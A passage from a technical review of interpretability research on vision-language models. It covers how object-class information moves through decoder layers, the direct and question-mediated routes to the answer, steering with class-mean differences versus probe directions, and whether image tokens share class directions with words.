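These experiments used broad categories such as "dog" and "bicycle". A whippet and an Italian greyhound may differ in only a few patches, and the tokens would then be less interchangeable than the table suggests.

### The layers that read the object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues then looked for the layers where the models extract this information. They blocked all positions after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. This hurt classification most in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL. Blocking attention in a single layer had little effect, so the models probably extract the class over several layers.

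Attention in each layer consists of parallel operations called heads, and the researchers tested these one by one. They took 50 photographs along with the versions that had the object painted out, and asked whether the object was in the picture. They then copied one head's activations at the prompt positions from the original's run into the edited picture's run and computed

MF = (P_base − P_patched) / (P_base − P_source)

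Here P is the perplexity of the right answer, and it falls as the model becomes more confident in that answer. "Base" is the run without the object and "source" is the run with it. A head scores 1 if it restores the answer by itself and 0 if it contributes nothing. Nearly all heads scored about 0. The exceptions for classification were mostly in layers 11–16 of LLaVA and 16–22 of InternVL. They were mostly different from the heads that mattered for locating objects. The top ten heads for the two tasks shared two heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL.

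This is limited evidence about how the models name a class, because the question "Is there a dog in the image?" already contains the word "dog". The heads may help the model check for a dog without helping it produce the word. The models also tended to answer yes to such questions, even for 56–70% of objects that the researchers had painted out. Removing the most important classification heads made the models much worse at locating objects, but the researchers didn't report how it affected naming them.

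Rajaram and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at every image token in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, one layer at a time, and let the model write its answer. Doing this in the early layers ruined the text, but doing it after layer 12 of the decoder's 32 layers had almost no effect. They concluded that the image information has moved into the text tokens by then.

The measure doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a language model rated how coherent the answers were, not whether they named the right object. A fluent description of the wrong object would still get full marks. The early collapse is also ambiguous, because zero vectors in the first layers may disrupt the decoder for reasons unrelated to the missing class. The experiment shows that LLaVA-NeXT can write sensible sentences without image tokens after layer 12, but not that it can still name the class.

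Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, had already used a measure closer to the class. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 COCO photographs, and used GPT-4 to compare the objects in its normal description with those it named after a knockout. Their F1 score combines the share of the original objects that the model still named after the knockout with the share of objects named after the knockout that were in the original description. Because the comparison was noisy, the score was only about 0.8 even when the knockout had no effect.

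Blocking access to the image tokens after layer 40 hardly changed the score. Allowing access only in layers 20–40, a quarter of the model, kept it between 0.75 and 0.81. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the corresponding range was layers 4–20. LLaVA-1.5 7B uses the same 32-layer decoder as LLaVA-NeXT 7B, so its image tokens probably still contribute some object names after layer 12, although the range alone doesn't show how much those later layers add.

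### Through the question or past it

Information from the image tokens can reach the last position in two ways. The last position can attend to the image tokens directly, or it can attend to question tokens that have already attended to them. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, call these the direct and the text-mediated pathway. They used patching to find out which one Qwen3-VL-4B normally takes.

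For object recognition, the researchers paired COCO photographs that shared a question, such as "What is the person holding?". They began the model's reply with "It is a" so that the next word would name the object. Suppose one photograph shows a banana and the other a laptop. The researchers ran the model on the banana photograph but replaced the activations of the question's tokens at every layer with those from the laptop run. If the class normally reaches the answer through the question's tokens, the model should now say "laptop".

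The answer matched the photograph in 59 of 61 pairs (96.7%) and matched the image in all 200 pairs of simple drawn shapes. The 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL followed the photograph in every pair. In single-layer patching, copying the other photograph's image tokens changed the answer even at late layers, while copying the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. For questions about where one object was relative to another, 91.4% of answers on photographs followed the question's tokens instead.

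The recognition result is narrow because it covers only 61 pairs and 22 everyday categories, though a split of 59 to 2 is hard to explain by chance. "Direct" is also used loosely here, because the researchers did not patch the special tokens that mark the end of the image and the start of the model's reply, so some of the class information could reach the last position through them.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt can change which tokens carry the class to the answer. When the prompt did this ("Answer only with circle, square, …"), patching the question's tokens did change the model's answer for recognition, especially in the middle layers. Rewording the question without listing answers made no difference. This is likely because the token for "circle" comes after the image and can pick up evidence of a circle in it, so the last position only has to select the best-supported option.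 If so, a multiple-choice ImageNet test and an open question about the same photo could rely on different parts of the network.

Qwen3-VL can also use the text-mediated route for recognition when it has to. Salazar and colleagues gave it an image of random noise and inserted the question's activations from the run on the real photograph. The model named the object correctly for 81.9% of 144 photographs, and for 91.7% when they used a black image instead of noise. The question's tokens had therefore picked up the object's identity, even though the model ignored it when a real photograph was present. Blocking the last position from attending to the image tokens in all layers raised accuracy on photographs by 1.4 points, so from this knockout alone one would wrongly conclude that the direct route doesn't matter.

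Salazar and colleagues repeated the experiments on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They report that patching gave broadly the same routes in all three models, with the direct route for recognition. The knockouts on drawn shapes, however, show a large difference between LLaVA and the other two:

| Connection blocked in all layers | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
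| Image to last position | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Image to question | 100.0% | 100.0% | 24.5% |
| Question to last position | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.5% |
| (No image at all) | 24.5% | 26.5% | 24.5% |

When LLaVA's question tokens could not attend to the image, the model did no better than with no image, even though its last position could still attend to every image token. Kaduri and colleagues found the same when models described images. When the question tokens could not attend to the image, their models' F1 score was zero, and InternVL2 replied that it could not describe images. When the generated words could not attend to the image instead, the score was 0.4, so the question tokens had stored enough information about the image for a rough description.

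The patching and knockout results for LLaVA may be compatible if its question tokens have to register that there is an image, or what to look for in it, before the last position can use the image tokens. Patching would not reveal this, because both runs include an image. The class itself could still pass directly from the image tokens to the last position. Another possibility is that both routes carry the class in LLaVA, and the original copy outweighs the patched one.

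### Does the class leave the image tokens by layer 12?

Rajaram and colleagues' result seems to contradict the direct route. If the last position reads the class from the image tokens at late layers, zeroing those tokens after layer 12 should make the model's answers worse.

Part of the conflict comes from the measure, since a model can lose the class without its text becoming less coherent. The method may also contribute. Zeroing removes information, but by layer 12 the question's tokens may already hold enough to replace it, as they did when Qwen3-VL received a noise image. The model could then do without the image tokens after layer 12, even if it normally uses them.

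The models also differ. Unlike LLaVA, Qwen3-VL feeds encoder features into several decoder layers, and LLaVA depends much more on its question tokens in the knockouts. Rajaram and colleagues also found that adding a class vector to LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens has less effect at deeper layers. This independently supports their conclusion, because adding a vector does not remove the original information and so shouldn't make the model use a backup route.

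Earlier knockout studies of LLaVA disagreed in a similar way. Neo and colleagues used 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", again starting the reply with "It is a". When they blocked the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in layers 15–24, LLaVA-1.5 kept 82% of its performance. When they blocked this attention in all layers, it kept 67%. So LLaVA reads some of the object's identity directly from these tokens after layer 12, but it keeps most of its correct answers without that connection.

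Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that little information passes directly from the image to the last position. They tested four LLaVA models, including the one Rajaram and colleagues used, on six kinds of question about photographs, and blocked connections in windows of nine layers. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, which has 40 layers, blocking the connections from the image to the question in the first few layers lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60%. Blocking them around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the six kinds of question. The early drop came mostly from the background patches and the later one from the patches showing the relevant objects. Information then passed from the question to the last position in the middle layers. Blocking the connections from the image to the last position changed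 little.

The choice of questions could explain much of the disagreement. Three of the six kinds of question name the possible answers, as in "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?", and none asks the model to name an object in its own words. Salazar and colleagues would expect the text-mediated route under these conditions. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues also found that the transfer of object information is mostly over soon after layer 10, which fits the layer-12 result well.

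*From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a newer knockout study, found the same pattern outside LLaVA. Blocking the audio and video from the question caused large drops in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, while blocking them from the last position changed almost nothing. But Qwen3-VL's recognition accuracy also held up under the second knockout, even though patching showed that it was using the direct route. The Omni result is therefore weak evidence about which route the model uses.

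The evidence for LLaVA suggests that much of the class information moves into the question's tokens early, and that some is read directly from the image tokens in later layers. For Qwen3-VL, the evidence favours direct reading whenever the question is open. A cleaner test of the layer-12 claim would be to copy the image tokens from a whippet photo's run into a teapot photo's run at layer 13 of LLaVA-NeXT, and see whether this changes the model's answer about what the picture shows.

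### When the question comes before the image

All of this assumes that the image tokens stay the same whatever the user asks. That is true in LLaVA, but other models accept text before the image, so a question placed there can change the image tokens.

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B pictures of a few coloured shapes. They placed a question such as "What shapes are above the green square?" before the picture and trained linear probes on each shape's image tokens to tell whether the question was about that shape. The probes were near chance (50%) in the early layers and became accurate in the middle to late ones. When the text before the picture described shapes without asking a question, the probes stayed at chance in every layer.

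The mark that distinguishes the relevant object also affects the answer. Song and colleagues averaged, over many pictures, the difference between an object's activations when the question was about it and when it wasn't. Adding this vector to a different object's activations, or subtracting it from the right one's, changed the answer in about 60% of attempts for counting questions and nearly always for the other two types. A random vector of the same length did worse. Vectors computed from the drawn shapes also worked on 100 COCO photographs. Adding such a vector to one object's tokens and subtracting it from another's could make the model name the wrong object as the one to the left of a bottle.

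The question can also strengthen particular properties in the image tokens. Song and colleagues built a vector for each shape and colour with the averaging method that Savietto and colleagues used. The image tokens had larger components along the shape vectors after the instruction "Focus on the shape of each object in the image", and along the colour vectors after the matching instruction about colour. In the late layers, an object that the question identified by position also had stronger shape and colour components, although the question mentioned neither property.

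To test whether this strengthening matters, the researchers stopped updating the relevant object's tokens from a chosen layer onwards. The model became less confident in the right shape or colour whichever layer they chose, including the last few. So Qwen2.5-VL still uses its image tokens late in the decoder, at least when the question comes first.

Song and colleagues tested shapes and colours, not object classes. If classes behave the same way, a whippet photograph will produce different image tokens after a question about the breed than after one about the weather, and a class mean computed without a question will match neither exactly.

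## Changing the class by adding a difference of class averages

Blanking, blocking and copying tokens show where the class information is, but little about its form. If a VLM represents "dog" and "pizza" as directions, adding the right vector to the model's activations for a dog photo should make it describe a pizza. Rajaram and colleagues tried this steering on random pairs of ImageNet classes, adding the difference between the two classes' mean activations.

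### Computing and adding the vector

The method needs a source class (the one in the photograph), a target class and one decoder layer ℓ.

1. Compute the class means μ_source and μ_target at layer ℓ from images of both classes.
2. Subtract the means: v = μ_target − μ_source.
3. Show the model a new photograph of the source class with a question, and add the same vector to every image token at layer ℓ, multiplied by a strength α:

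   h_i(ℓ) ← h_i(ℓ) + αv

4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

This is a form of contrastive activation addition, which *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) describes for a text-only model. It averages over hundreds of pairs of prompts, which gives a less noisy vector than an earlier method that used a single pair. The text-only version adds the vector at every position after the prompt, whereas Rajaram and colleagues add it to the image tokens.

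In the earlier example, the dog mean is (2, 0, 0), the pizza mean is (0, 2, 0), and a dog photo has r = (1.8, 0.4, 1.0), where the third coordinate describes the setting. The steering vector is therefore v = (−2, 2, 0). Before steering, the score for pizza minus the score for dog is −1.2 − 1.6 = −2.8. Adding αv to every token also adds αv to their average, so the difference becomes

s_pizza − s_dog = −2.8 + α‖v‖² = −2.8 + 8α

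The dog and pizza readings are equal at α = 0.35, where r = (1.1, 1.1, 1.0), and the pizza reading is higher above that. At α = 1, r is (−0.2, 2.4, 1.0). The reading for the setting stays at 1.0 throughout, so a model that described a dog on a lawn should now describe a pizza on a lawn.

There is a theoretical reason to expect α = 1 to work. Under the assumptions of linear discriminant analysis, the two classes differ only in their centres, so adding v turns the dog distribution exactly into the pizza distribution. If their scatter also differs, adding v matches only the centres.

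Even then, the match holds only for the average token. Suppose the object covers a third of the picture and only its tokens differ between the classes, by a vector d. The class means then differ by d/3. Adding d/3 to every token gives the right average. But it moves the object's tokens only a third of the way and also pushes the background tokens towards "pizza", a combination that no photograph of a pizza would produce.

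### The ImageNet experiment

Rajaram and colleagues drew random pairs of classes and steered LLaVA-NeXT 7B from one class to the other. The main text gives 50 pairs and the appendix 200, without explaining the difference. Either number is a tiny sample of the 999,000 ordered pairs, and random pairs are rarely similar. Since 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, only about 1.4% of pairs would consist of two breeds, which is about one pair in a sample of 50 or three in a sample of 200. The experiment therefore tests many changes such as lion to backpack but few such as husky to whippet.

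For each steered image, the model answered nine questions in up to 200 tokens. Six were general: what the image shows, what the thing is for, where one would find it, how large it usually is, what makes it distinctive, and how to explain the picture to a child. The other three named one or both classes, for example by asking which of the two the image was more related to.

The language model GPT-4o mini gave each answer two scores, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The steering score measures how far the answer has moved towards the target class, and the coherence score measures whether the text is well formed. A perfect description of the target would get the highest score on both, while an empty answer would get the lowest coherence score and a neutral steering score. A weak vector leaves the original description in place, but a very strong one can garble the text. To compare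 sets of vectors, the researchers therefore varied the strength and plotted the best available trade-offs between the two scores.

By this measure, the differences of class means worked well, and far better than random vectors. Vectors taken from the words for the classes did no better than random ones. The comparison is between whole sets of vectors, so it doesn't show how many individual pairs failed.

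The researchers also checked the judge against paid human raters. To test coherence, they took 600 answers from across the range of scores, 100 of them unsteered, and asked raters which of two answers to the same question was more coherent. Each comparison received ten ratings. To test steering, they asked raters which of four classes best fitted an answer: the target, the original class or one of two distractors. The judge's scores agreed closely with the human choices in both tests.

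This makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of GPT-4o mini. But the raters and the judge both see only the answer, so they can't tell whether the model has changed the class of the object or added something typical of the target class to the scene. The three questions that name a class also make the target easier to reach, because the model only has to agree with a word already in the prompt.

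Steering worked best in the early to middle layers, and a vector of the same size had less effect deeper in the decoder. Rajaram and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer using its image tokens in late layers. Scale could also explain part of the drop, because activations often grow longer with depth in transformers, which makes a vector of fixed length a smaller relative change. Setting the strength as a fraction of the length of the activations at each layer would separate the two explanations.

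### What the steered descriptions keep and pick up

When Rajaram and colleagues steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The class changed but the outdoor setting survived, as in the three-coordinate example. The paper also prints descriptions of four photographs at increasing strengths:

| Photograph | Target | Moderate strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|
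| Chicken standing on leaves | Pizza | Roasted chicken on dried leaves or herbs | Sliced pizza on a wooden table |
| Two lions against a white background | Backpack | Two people in lion costumes | Two people wearing backpacks, with a white wall behind them |
| Pot on a stove | Groom | Someone's hands holding the pot | Man in a suit at a podium |
| Basketball player | Lemon | Person in a yellow top holding a yellow object, possibly a lemon | Person in a bright yellow top |

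The edit preserves much of the original picture. When it turns two lions into people with backpacks, there are still two figures and the background is still white.

Adding the vectors at moderate strength also shows what they contain. Before the model reaches "backpack", it adds people, presumably because many ImageNet photos of backpacks show someone wearing one. Before "groom" it adds hands, and before "pizza" it turns a live chicken into food. The clearest example is lemon, where at high strength the model mentions only the colour yellow and no fruit. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens, but they are hard to explain if the vectors contain only the class.

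### Background and other correlates

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of photographs. In the earlier variation of the example, people photograph dogs outdoors more often than pizzas, so the dog mean is (2, 0, 1) and the steering vector is (−2, 2, −1). Adding it at α = 1 lowers the setting coordinate by 1. The model might then describe a pizza indoors, even though the steering was meant to change only the class.

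Pairs of images that differ only in the object avoid this problem, because the background cancels in the subtraction. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built such pairs from photographs edited to show the same scene with and without an object such as a cat. They averaged the difference in activations over 100 pairs per concept and added it to the residual stream of six VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3. At the best layer, the models mentioned the added object in 39.5% to 64.7% of tests, and in 58.7% on average.

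Steering towards an object can therefore work without help from a typical background. The figures are somewhat optimistic, since they come from the best-performing layer. Deng and colleagues also took their vectors from the last token of the input instead of the image tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what a background-free vector would do in Rajaram and colleagues' set-up. Matched pairs also keep the properties of the object itself. For example, a picture with a lemon has more yellow in it than the same picture without one.

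Subtracting the vector, particularly in deeper layers, made the models mention the object less often, but the internal score for the object's word rose sharply. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model compensates by relying more on the image through a separate cross-attention mechanism. The models they tested have no such mechanism because they process image and text tokens in one sequence, so the rise is still unexplained.

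### When the vector is too strong

The new class's lead on a linear probe keeps growing as the vector gets stronger, whether or not the activations still resemble those of real photos. At α = 3, the dog photo's average becomes (−4.2, 6.4, 1.0), and pizza outscores dog by 21.2, so a probe would give pizza a probability close to 1. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, a typical pizza photo lies at a squared distance of about 3 from the pizza mean, but this point lies at 38. The decoder has never processed anything like it, and the probe's scores don't show this.

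*Why Steering Works* (2026) builds this idea into a model of steering in language models. It assumes that ordinary activations lie on or near a curved surface, called a manifold, and that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the further steering pushes it from that surface. Deng and colleagues' results fit this assumption. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 made their VLMs mention the added object more often. At α = 5, the vector still worked well in the middle layers, but its success rate fell sharply in the last ones. The text's similarity to the target concept still kept rising, which suggests that the model was producing related words without giving a proper answer.

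Adding even a moderate vector can move an activation off the manifold if the natural path between two concepts is curved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions about the days of the week, such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering in a straight line gave output probabilities far from any the model normally produces, while steering along a curve fitted to the activations moved the answers smoothly from one day to the next. Unlike days, dogs and pizzas have no natural order, so steering between them in a straight line may do little harm. It could do more harm for properties such as hue, whose vectors form a loop in VLMs.

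### Class means against probe weights

Rajaram and colleagues trained probes to read the class and used class averages to change it. They don't report steering with the probes' weights, which can point in a very different direction from the difference of class averages.

As an invented example, suppose the averages for "pizza" and "dog" differ by 2 in the first of two coordinates and not at all in the second. Lighting adds the same random amount, with variance 9, to both coordinates, and each coordinate also has separate noise with variance 1. The difference of means is (2, 0). The best linear probe has weights proportional to (10, −9), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the lighting. Classifying images by their position along the difference of means gets about 38% wrong, while the probe gets about 23% wrong. But steering along the probe's direction changes the second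 coordinate almost as much as the first, even though the second is unrelated to the class.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows a similar pattern in text models, where two sets of activations can overlap heavily along the line between their means and still be fairly easy for a linear classifier to separate. The two directions are related by a simple formula. If S is the covariance within each class, the best probe is w = S⁻¹v, so multiplying by S gives back the difference of means:

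Sw = v

In the example, S has 10 on its diagonal and 9 elsewhere, and S(10, −9) = (19, 0), which points along (2, 0).

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call these unrelated signals distractors and measure their effect in image classifiers. They added known features to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin, and recorded how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to the direction of the true change than a linear classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the images better. The test somewhat favours the difference of means, because it also defines the true change as a difference in activations.

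A difference of class means can also be worse than a probe's direction, because it includes features that merely accompany the class. In the lawn example, steering with the probe's direction would barely change the grass. But the probe's direction includes features that help the probe cancel noise, so which direction is cleaner depends on which kind of unwanted feature is more common in the data.

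Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the directions in between as well. They used the family

w_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹v

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the best probe, and as λ grows it turns towards the difference of means. In the lawn example, S has 1, 1 and 9 on its diagonal, and the average variance is τ = 11/3. At λ = τ the direction is proportional to (−2, 2, −0.37). Its last coordinate lies between −1/9 for the best probe and −1 for the difference of means.

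Using only text inputs, they tested 13 values of λ and the difference of means on three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B) and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. To compare the directions fairly, they set each one's strength so that it changed the models' next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For every model and concept, the best probe had λ near τ. It ranked an example with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. The best steering directions had λ between 10τ and 316τ, which made them much closer to the difference of means.

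The effect of the choice of direction depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two was 27% to 56% stronger than the difference of means. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers matched the texts used for probing and steering.

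Experiments with images give a less consistent picture. In the colour swaps by Savietto and colleagues, class averages worked far better than probe directions in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, but in InternVL2.5 the probes also succeeded in 61.1% of attempts. The researchers also tried 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square". Here the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave a third object unchanged:

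| Direction | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Probe, restricted to 10 dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |

The last row shows the effect of keeping only the part of each probe direction that lies in a 10-dimensional space, the number of dimensions that six colours and six shapes should need if they vary independently. This made the probes far more effective, so their directions contained a useful part along with much that was irrelevant.

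The comparison is confounded, though, because the researchers trained the probes on scenes with several objects but computed the means from pictures of a single object. The probe's direction also determined which tokens the probe attended to, unlike the weights of an ordinary class probe.

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* compares the two on real photographs, including object names, which are closest to ImageNet classes. The researchers edited only the tokens covering the object in Qwen3-VL-4B, with a vector as long as the object's average token, and counted how often the model then gave the target answer. They computed the directions from 16 or 256 images for each of the four most common values in a category:

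| Direction | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means, 16 images | 19.8% | 27.0% | 21.8% | 14.9% | 21.3% |
| Probe weights, 16 images | 26.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| Class means, 256 images | 39.8% | 42.3% | 35.0% | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| Probe weights, 256 images | 57.0% | 50.7% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 5.0% |

For object names, class means did much better than the probe, which got worse with more data even though it is the better classifier. For colours and other attributes, the probe did better once it had 256 images. Savietto and colleagues' strong results for colour averages may depend on their synthetic pictures, where colour was unrelated to the kind of object. In real photographs, the average for "yellow" probably partly represents bananas and taxis.

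The side effects support this reading. With steering strong enough to succeed 40% of the time, the researchers asked the model unrelated questions about the same object. Steering an attribute with class means changed what the model called the object in 23.1% of cases, compared with 10.9% for probe weights. It also flipped 9.5% of unrelated yes-or-no answers, compared with 5.9% for probe weights. A later method that takes its vectors from the decoder's derivatives had smaller side effects than both.

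The probes may have failed on object names partly because of how the researchers tuned them. They chose the penalty on large weights that gave the best classification, but a heavier penalty turns a probe's direction towards the difference of means, much as λ does in Sadeghi and Becker's family. Their results suggest that steering works best with a larger penalty than classification does, which would be easy to check on object names.

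### Tests for a single class direction

Rajaram and colleagues found that adding one particular vector is often enough to make the model talk about another class. This finding is weaker than their conclusion that one-dimensional vectors in the residual stream represent an image's ImageNet class, because a vector can have this effect while combining many properties. They reproduced most of a vector's effect with about 20 vectors from a learned dictionary.

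Random vectors are a weak control, because almost any meaningful difference would beat them. A better control would be a vector of the same length computed from images that share the target's typical setting or colour but not its class. For "lemon", this could be the average activation for photographs of other yellow objects minus the average for the source class. If this vector raised the steering score nearly as much, most of the effect would come from the colour.

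*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) used a driving simulator to render scenes identical except for one feature, such as whether a pedestrian was present. Rendering dogs and pizzas in the same scenes would give class means with no average difference in background. Adding the resulting vector only to the object's tokens would also show whether the picnic came from a change to the object or to the surroundings.

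The one-dimensional claim itself needs a swap. Take the activations h of a dog photo and h′ of a pizza photo, and let v̂ be the steering vector scaled to length 1. Then replace only the dog photo's component along v̂:

h ← h + ((h′ − h) · v̂) v̂

If the dog photo has (1.8, 0.4, 1.0) and the pizza photo (0.3, 1.9, 0.2), the result is (0.3, 1.9, 1.0), which combines the class of the pizza photo with the setting of the dog photo. The reverse edit keeps this component from the dog photo and takes everything else from the pizza photo, which gives (1.8, 0.4, 0.2). If a single direction represents the class, the model should output "pizza" after the first edit and still output "dog" after the second. If the second edit also produces "pizza", the model can get the class from other directions too.

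Researchers should run these edits on similar classes as well as random ones. Changing a husky into a whippet while keeping the same lawn would be a much harder test than changing hay bales into pizza. The steered answers could be compared with the model's answers about a photo of a whippet on that lawn.

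## Whether words and images share class directions

The class means used for steering came from photographs. The decoder also has vectors for the word "dog", which it learned from text before it was connected to an image encoder. If those vectors pointed the same way as the class direction for pictures of dogs, researchers could find the direction for any class from its name, without labelled photographs. CLIP is trained to match image and text vectors, but LLaVA's training never compares its image tokens with words.

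### Separate regions, similar directions

Image tokens and word vectors are far apart in a VLM. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured this in 16 combinations of model and dataset. The average cosine similarity was 0.325 between two image tokens, 0.101 between two caption tokens, and 0.020 between an image token and a caption token. A linear probe distinguished image tokens from caption tokens with 99.9% accuracy.

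Image and text could still share class directions, because a class direction is a difference between vectors. As an invented example, take these four:

- dog photo = (10, 0, 2)
- pizza photo = (10, 0, −2)
- word "dog" = (0, 10, 2)
- word "pizza" = (0, 10, −2)

The dog photo and the word "dog" have a cosine similarity of only 0.04, while the dog and pizza photos have a similarity of 0.92. But subtracting the dog vector from the pizza vector gives (0, 0, −4) for both the photos and the words.

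In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of this pattern in UniAR, a model that generates both text and images with the same weights. In its middle layers, the mean activation for happy images was over ten times closer to the mean for sad images than to the mean for happy sentences. But the vector from sad to happy images had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the vector from sad to happy sentences, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) made a similar comparison for object classes inside image encoders, using pictures of the written class names. The average similarity for matching pairs was about 0.23, and some encoders showed no significant match.

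Scores that compare all image tokens with all text tokens at once are less informative, because a high score can come from the decoder weights that both pass through. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* replaced the image tokens of 13 models with random noise of the same length. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but four standard similarity scores could not reliably distinguish the noise from real images. The main cause was the decoder's feed-forward networks, whose output weights push any input towards the same few directions. These scores usually rise with depth, and researchers have taken the rise to mean that the decoder gradually merges images and text, but the shared weights may also produce it. Evidence for shared class directions therefore has to come from individual concepts.

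### Three lenses

A lens labels an internal vector with words. Krojer and colleagues describe three lenses with one recipe. Let h be the vector of an image token at some decoder layer, and let each candidate word j have a reference vector r_j. The lens computes

s_j = f(h, r_j)

for every candidate, where f measures similarity, and returns the words with the highest scores.

| Lens | Reference vectors r_j | Similarity f | Image tokens with a fitting word |
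|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Input vectors of the vocabulary | Cosine similarity | 32% |
| Logit lens | Rows of the unembedding matrix | Dot product | 24% |
| LatentLens | Vectors of words inside captions | Cosine similarity | 68% |

The first two lenses use vectors already in the decoder and can only return vocabulary entries, many of which are word fragments. The unembedding matrix also scores words by how well they fit as the next word, and the best fit doesn't always describe the token. For example, in a picture of printed text, Krojer and colleagues found a token that LatentLens labelled "couch" and the logit lens labelled "potato".

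LatentLens runs 2.99 million image captions through the language model as plain text and stores vectors for the words at eight of the model's layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry. It then finds the stored vectors nearest to h. Since each one comes from a known caption, the lens can return a whole word or its sentence. For a patch of a church tower, the nearest vector might be "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The lens can also return "belfry", although the vocabulary splits it into "b", "elf" and "ry".

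Krojer and colleagues tested the lenses on 15 VLMs: nine that they built by training only a projector, and six off-the-shelf models. GPT-5 judged each token from the picture, with the token's patch and its neighbours marked, and the top five words from a lens. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word described something visible in the marked area, was related to it, or described something elsewhere in the picture. On 1,020 cases, Cohen's κ between GPT-5 and human annotators was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a κ of 0.68 means they agreed in 84% of cases.

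The percentages in the table are averages over all models and layers. LatentLens labelled 60–85% of tokens in almost all of the nine purpose-built models at nearly every layer, including models whose encoder, DINOv2, was trained without text. The logit lens labelled fewer than 25% in early layers, but 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of the models built on OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Among the off-the-shelf models, LatentLens labelled 86% on Molmo-7B, 55–62% on LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33–35% on LLaVA-NeXT 34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

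These figures probably overstate how precisely image tokens match words. Each lens gets five attempts, and a loosely related word counts as a match. LatentLens also draws its candidates from descriptions of pictures, so even a randomly chosen one, such as "tree" or "white", has a fair chance of fitting a photograph. A random vocabulary entry is much less likely to fit. The word "dog" would pass for the whippet, so the test doesn't show whether the token is nearer to "whippet" than to "greyhound".

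### Why early image tokens resemble mid-layer text

LatentLens can match an image token with text from any stored layer, and the best match often comes from a deeper layer than the token's own. In the model combining OLMo with SigLIP, image tokens at the decoder's input had most of their nearest neighbours in layer 8 of the text. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the most similar vectors came from layer 16 whatever the depth of the image token. All six off-the-shelf models showed a similar jump, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap.

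This makes sense because a patch vector has already been through the whole image encoder, so it reflects its context when it enters the decoder. The input vector for "crane", by contrast, is the same for the bird and the machine, and the decoder needs several layers to work out the meaning from the surrounding words. The projector appears to place patch vectors near text vectors that have had a similar amount of processing.

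The length of their vectors helps keep image tokens there. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that image tokens are much longer than text tokens. Each layer adds an update to the vector, and a perpendicular update of length 5 turns a vector of length 5 by 45°, but a vector of length 100 by only about 3°. Shrinking the image tokens to a hundredth of their length made the early layers change them about as much as they change text, and the model understood images less well.

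They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B so that image tokens skipped the first layers. Its average score over several groups of benchmarks was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the original model. The early layers therefore contribute little to processing images, which is consistent with image tokens matching mid-layer text. Krojer and colleagues also checked whether a few dominant dimensions determined the cosine similarities, which would make the match an artefact, and found no systematic evidence of this.

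### Image tokens without meaning

Fan and colleagues used the embedding lens, which they call EmbedLens, along with clustering to find out which image tokens carry any meaning at the decoder's input. They sorted the tokens into three groups:

- Sink tokens are almost identical in every picture, and some of them attract a lot of attention in the decoder.
- Dead tokens also hardly vary between pictures, but they attract little attention.
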